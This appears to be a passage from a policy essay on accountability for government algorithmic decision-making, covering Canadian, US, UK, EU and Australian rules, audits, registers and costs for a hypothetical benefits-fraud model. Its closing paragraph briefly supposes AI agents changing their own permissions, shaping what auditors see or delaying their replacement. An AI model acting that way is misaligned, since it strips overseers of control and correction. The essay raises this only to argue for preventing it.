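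The German condition has a different gap, because an office can avoid it by having an official approve every score with a click. Canada's rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, is wider. It applies to any system that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a person, including systems that only assist an official. But the directive is an instruction from ministers to departments, and ministers can rewrite it without a vote in parliament, so it restrains departments more than it restrains the government.

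### Who sets the goal and the level of scrutiny

Parliament, or a minister through a published regulation, should decide how bad it is to suspect an innocent person compared with missing a fraudster, and the office should calculate its threshold from that. A manager could then no longer decide one evening to flag more people. The drawback is that mistakes would take longer to fix. The regulation could reduce this delay by letting the office flag fewer people immediately but requiring the full procedure to flag more. If the office then flagged too few people, taxpayers would bear the loss until the regulation changed, but no innocent person would lose a benefit because of it.

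The regulation would also have to cover retraining, because a new version of the model can flag different people at the same threshold. Before switching versions, the office could run the old and new ones on the same 100,000 files. If the results differed for more than, say, 500 people, the office would need the same approval as for a new threshold.

Canada makes approval depend on how much harm a system could do. A department answers 65 questions about the system's risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The resulting score puts the system on one of four levels. Before the government amended its directive in June 2025, systems on the two lower levels needed no special approval to operate. Those on the third needed approval from the department's most senior official, and those on the fourth needed approval from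 the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability of senior officials among the aims of the amendments.

The weak point is that the department itself answers the questions that determine how closely others examine its system. American agencies similarly decide which of their own systems count as "high-impact" and so need extra safeguards under the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum that governs most federal use of AI. The National Law Review explains that high-impact systems are those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as a person's rights, privacy or safety.

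*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the federal government's published lists of AI uses for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Of 272 uses it traced that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 fell outside the high-impact category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about their impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 directly to the lowest category, which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. Agencies did have to explain why a system they had presumed to be high-impact was not, but the Department of Justice gave the same one-sentence explanation for all 32 of its systems in that group. PATTERN, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the 2025 list because one part of the Justice Department classified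 it as high-impact and another did not.

Some of the changes were probably right. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy moved two of Microsoft's general-purpose office assistants out of the category. These assistants do not seem to have ruled anyone. But if an agency gives no reason for a change, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting a mistake or evading the rules. A separate body, such as the state auditor, should therefore have to agree before an agency lowers a classification. That body would need staff who understand both benefits law and statistics, and agencies would sometimes have to wait for its decision.

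### What the contract has to allow

If the office buys its model from a vendor, most of these controls depend on the contract. Canada's directive requires departments that use proprietary software to obtain every released version of it. The government must also keep the right to test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts do so. A vendor is then unlikely to be able to use trade secrecy to keep a court from learning how a score was produced.

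The American memorandum requires less. It tells agencies to "consider" terms that would prevent dependence on one vendor, and advises them to retain rights to government data. The Federation of American Scientists adds that agencies and vendors can struggle to decide when in a purchase to assess a system's risks. An agency that waits until after signing may have to stop using a system it has already agreed to pay for.

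The contract also has to let the office leave the vendor. It should give the office the right to the data, the current model and the documentation needed to run it, and require the vendor to keep the system working while a successor takes over. Terms like these raise the price and deter some bidders. A small town has little bargaining power against a multinational company, so it may have to buy jointly with other towns or go without the system. Rights of access are also of little use if nobody in the office knows how to test a model. Canada's public register of AI systems has no field showing whether a department has ever used its right to test one.

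### Publication before use

People cannot object to a program they have never heard of, so the office should have to describe the model in a public register before using it. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard imposes this kind of duty on central government. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes its template, which has a plain summary for the public and a more detailed tier for experts. Publication became mandatory in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, reports that departments met a target to publish records by the end of that year for every relevant tool they had identified by March, and that 125 records are now public. However, the target left out the many public bodies attached to departments, which the standard also covers. It also counted only the tools that departments had identified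 themselves, so they could meet it even if they had missed others.

The Dutch register, in which Amsterdam described Smart Check, is no more reliable a guide to what a system does to people. Das and colleagues cite studies that found Dutch organisations disclosed information selectively and managed their entries very unevenly. Research using such registers has also uncovered problems that the system's entry did not reveal, including wrongful refusals of benefits.

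Canada opened its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in it. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies had entries, though some of the others may use no AI. The entries described what the software could do and how much work it would save, but rarely how staff learned to use it or what they should do when its output was uncertain. The study concludes that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". A claimant could learn that a program was used in her case without learning how to challenge it.

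The American list is much longer, and it grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 3,611 for 2025. But GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found incomplete and inaccurate data in earlier lists, two of which included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Congress requires agencies to keep the lists, but the budget office writes the questions they answer. For 2025 it dropped a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

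Agencies can also change their answers without explanation. The Department of Homeland Security used Hurricane Score in case reviews, where an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In its 2024 entry, the department reported an established process for contesting the outcome, but in 2025 it reported that the law barred an appeal. Someone who read only the later entry would not have known that the answer had changed. The comparison of the three American lists recommends permanent identification numbers, a record of every revision, and reasons whenever an agency reclassifies a system.

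Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative. The royal commission had asked for much more, including that independent experts get access to the rules and algorithms themselves.

Publication costs little compared with most safeguards, and agencies probably neglect it because they face no penalty for doing so. A parliament could give anyone who loses a benefit through an unregistered program the right to have a person decide her case afresh. This would be safer than making every decision by an unregistered program void, since one missing form might then undo 100,000 correct payments. It would also give agencies a reason to keep their entries up to date and claimants' lawyers a reason to check them.

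### Testing by people the office does not choose

Canada's directive requires outside experts to review all systems except those at the lowest level, and departments must publish the review or a summary before launch. Systems at the highest level need at least two experts. But the department chooses the experts, and may pick a contractor who might hope for more work from it. It can also avoid the review by publishing the system's specifications in an academic journal. Expertise matters as well as independence. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often oversaw the early Canadian impact assessments, and that assessments improved when lawyers and specialists in the relevant field took part. Nearly half of the published assessments were for the immigration department's systems.

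Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe whom the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must then notify a regulator but do not need its approval. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so this duty begins on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and compliance cannot be measured yet.

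In the United States, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact systems or stop using them. The safeguards include testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Labor replied that it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use, after leaving many answers blank in the government-wide list. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither responded nor published an update. These results don't show how well agencies applied the safeguards, since an agency can fill in the testing field after a poor test. The memorandum also exempts AI in national security systems, which are the hardest for outsiders to examine.

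The fraud model should be tested by someone whom the office neither chooses nor pays. Parliament's auditor could investigate the files of 1,000 innocent recipients and count how many the model had flagged. If the true rate of wrongful flags were 5 per cent, the measured rate would usually fall between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, which is precise enough to judge the model as a whole. The sample would be too small to judge how the model treats a minority that made up 5 per cent of recipients, because it would include only about 50 of them, with two or three wrongful flags expected. Even if the model wrongly flagged that group twice as often as everyone else, the auditor might find only four or five wrongful flags, which could be due to chance.

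The auditor would therefore have to investigate far more people from the minority than their share of the population would suggest. Being investigated is intrusive, and some of them might reasonably feel that the auditor was treating them as suspects in order to prove that the office was not doing so. The investigation should not affect anyone's benefits unless it finds serious fraud, and the auditor should tell people this.

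### Notice, and what it costs to review first

For all but the lowest-level systems, Canada's directive requires a plain-language notice that a program will make or help make a decision. The notice should also give the program's number in the register, so that a claimant or her adviser can look it up. But notice has little value without a remedy. The American memorandum calls for high-impact systems to have an appeal process, but a footnote states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't enforce it if an agency offers no appeal.

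Whether she keeps the benefit while she appeals also matters. German law ordinarily suspends an administrative decision when the person concerned objects to it, but it has long made an exception for decisions that withdraw the basic benefit for job seekers. The rule therefore doesn't protect some of the people who most need the money while they wait. A better rule for the fraud model would keep every payment going until an official had found evidence of fraud and, if the person appealed, until a tribunal had decided that first appeal. Some fraudsters would appeal only to gain time, which is a reason to limit this protection to one appeal.

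The cost of the first of these delays is easy to calculate. The model flags 6,100 people, most of them innocent. At two hours each, reviewing them takes 12,200 hours, which requires about eight full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. If each reviewer costs 64,000 euros a year including overheads, the office pays 512,000 euros, or about 84 euros per flag. That is less than a week's benefit for someone who receives 500 euros a month.

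Fraudsters also keep their benefit until an official reviews their file. If all 6,100 flags arrive in January, eight reviewers need more than 11 months to review them. The average file waits nearly six months, and the 1,200 fraudsters receive about 3.4 million euros while they wait. With 31 reviewers, the office finishes in three months, the average wait falls to six weeks, and the fraudsters receive about 900,000 euros. Both reviews take 12,200 hours of work, so the faster one adds only recruitment and training costs. Spreading the flags evenly over the year would also prevent the backlog, because about 508 would arrive each month and eight reviewers can examine 533.

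Reviewers will also clear some people by mistake. If they miss one fraudster in ten, 120 people will keep receiving 6,000 euros a year each, or 720,000 euros in total. The review also won't catch the 800 fraudsters whom the model never flagged, who together receive 4.8 million euros a year. Some of the reviewers' time might be better spent looking for them.

Even the slow review costs less than 5 million euros in staff and lost money. If the office instead stopped every flagged payment and one innocent person in ten appealed, the 4,410 innocent people who did not appeal would lose about 26.5 million euros in a year. The office's accounts would show that loss as a saving, so parliament should require the review rather than leave the choice to the office or the finance ministry. The comparison depends on the model being wrong about most of the people it flags. If nearly all its flags were right,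 waiting for a review would protect few innocent people and let many more fraudsters keep collecting payments. In urgent cases, such as a gang about to move a large sum abroad, the office could ask a judge for permission to stop a payment at once.

These eight reviewers would be a check on the model only if they had the time, evidence and freedom to disagree with it. An office that hired four and gave them an hour per file would save 256,000 euros but might lose most of the benefit.

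### Renewal and the off switch

Permission to use the model should expire after perhaps three years unless parliament renews it. The office would then have to show that the model was still worth using, instead of leaving critics to prove otherwise, as permanent permission does. Legislators may still renew everything in one vote without reading the evidence. Requiring the auditor's latest results to be public for three months before the vote would make this harder, though not impossible.

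Canada requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that a significant modification calls for a new assessment, which may reveal further requirements. But a department can keep using the system if nobody outside the department objects.

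The American deadline had more force because agencies had to comply or stop using the system. It seems to have led to some withdrawals. Veterans Affairs took four high-impact systems out of use, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage, and the Department of State retired one. In July 2026 Homeland Security retired four more, including Hurricane Score. It is unclear how many of these systems the agencies would have dropped anyway. An agency can also ask its chief AI officer for a waiver if a safeguard would unacceptably impede its critical operations. FedScoop reported that agencies had made little use of waivers by April 2026. Waivers may become more common as agencies learn to use them.

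A legal duty to stop is useful only if the office can work without the model. Canada's directive requires continuity plans in case systems with higher impact levels become unavailable. But a written plan does not keep staff in practice. Suppose the other invented office, which automated 20,000 claims a year, kept sending a random 2 per cent of them to people who did not see the program's score. Those 400 claims would occupy two caseworkers at the old rate of 200 each. Two people could not take over from the program overnight, but they could train others, and the auditor could compare their decisions with the program's. If the office also ran without the program for one week each year, parliament would know before a crisis whether the program could be switched off.

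### Uniform rules and unusual cases

Some of these safeguards conflict. A uniform rule protects claimants from caseworkers' moods but may be wrong for people its designers did not consider. Smuha therefore recommends overseeing designers' choices during development, not only the system's results.

Even careful designers would miss something, such as the seasonal gaps in earnings that led an earlier model to wrongly refuse 300 workers. A caseworker with the power to make exceptions could help those who came to her, but they would depend on her willingness to help. The office could instead treat each exception as evidence about the rule. When a reviewer found that the model mishandled seasonal earnings, she would have to record the reason, and the office would have to reopen the other 299 cases and correct the model. If one reviewer noticed the problem, everyone in the same position would then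 be entitled to the same result.

A list of exceptions does not work for unusual hardship. If a woman misses a deadline because she was caring for a dying parent, no list is likely to cover her exact situation. The statute can allow a tribunal to excuse her, with published reasons. She would still depend on someone else's judgement, but that person would have no continuing power over her, and she could appeal the decision.

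### Openness and cheating

Officials often object that publishing how a model works would help people cheat. The objection fails when people can change the result only by changing the facts that matter. If a benefit stops when income reaches 900 euros a month, someone who works fewer hours to stay below that is complying with the law, and parliament can change the law if it dislikes the effect. The objection is stronger when people can easily fake the feature that the model uses. If an office flags companies whose invoices are always for round numbers, fraudsters who learn this will add a few cents to each invoice.

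The office could publish the model's goal, data sources and error rates, and disclose the features that people could easily fake only to the auditor, the tribunal and a parliamentary committee. But exceptions to openness tend to be broad. The American memorandum lets an agency withhold its code if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to the agency's "mission, programs, or operations", which could cover almost anything that embarrassed the agency. The office should therefore keep a feature secret only for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and then publish it unless it persuades the auditor to extend the period.

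Random checks reduce the need to keep the model secret. If the office investigates 1 per cent of recipients by lot, a fraudster cannot lower her chance of being one of the 1,000 by studying the model. Random checks also find kinds of fraud that the model does not detect. But if fraud is as rare as in the example, 98 per cent of these checks will fall on innocent people.

### Human appeals and new discretion

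A human tribunal brings back discretion, so those who recommend automation because it removes discretion may object to having one. Tribunal members will differ in severity, as caseworkers did, and a claimant's chance of winning may depend on who hears her case.

But tribunal members need not have the worrying kind of power that the caseworkers had. If the tribunal assigns cases by lot and publishes its reasons, a member cannot choose whose case she hears or quietly treat one person worse than another. Three members deciding together are less likely to reach an eccentric decision than one, though they cost three times as much. The law could also forbid a tribunal to leave a claimant worse off than she was before she appealed. Claimants could then appeal without being threatened by the tribunal's discretion, although the office would sometimes have to keep paying people who should not get the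 benefit.

The office must also follow the tribunal's reading of the law in similar cases. Otherwise the tribunal would protect only those who appealed, as happened in Australia. But a mistaken tribunal could then impose a bad rule on everyone, so the office needs its own right to appeal to a higher court. That court should be reluctant to defer to either side's software.

### Which decisions to keep from software

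The republican arguments support automating decisions like Portugal's electricity discount, where parliament has written a complete rule and a court can correct mistakes. Under these arguments, an office may also automate approvals more readily than refusals, because a person who receives a benefit straight away has less reason to fear whoever controls the program.

The arguments do rule out full automation where the law deliberately leaves the standard open. If a program decides what counts as reasonable suspicion or whether parents are fit to keep their child, its designers have in effect written a law that the legislature chose not to write. Software could still find documents or check dates for the person who decides. Canada's directive similarly requires a human to make the final decision for systems on its two highest levels, whose effects may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

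Irreversible harm is a separate reason to keep a decision from software. An appeal cannot help a person whom the police have shot, and a deported refugee may be unable to return even if she wins. In such cases the last check has to come before the act, and somebody has to be answerable for it. Prison sentences are also irreversible, since nobody can give back the years, and many people think that only humans should condemn offenders in any case. These arguments would also bar a program from ordering detention based on a prediction, but they do not settle whether a judge may see a risk score. The AI Act already forbids using only a profile or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime.

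Software should also not control the means citizens use to check the state. It should not make the final decision on who may vote, which appeals a court hears, or whether officials obey a ruling. Smuha mentions Hungary's plan to use facial recognition to monitor and counter Pride gatherings. Even a perfectly accurate system of that kind would make people afraid to protest, and protest is one way they contest what the government does. Legal safeguards would depend on the same government's willingness to keep them.

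For AI agents, this means that none should be able to change its own permissions, choose what the auditor sees or delay its own replacement. An engineer can enforce much of this by giving the agent access to payments but not to the controls over its settings and records. But somebody has to hold the password to those controls. If that person is the director of the benefits office, claimants still need the auditor, the tribunal and parliament to check the director.
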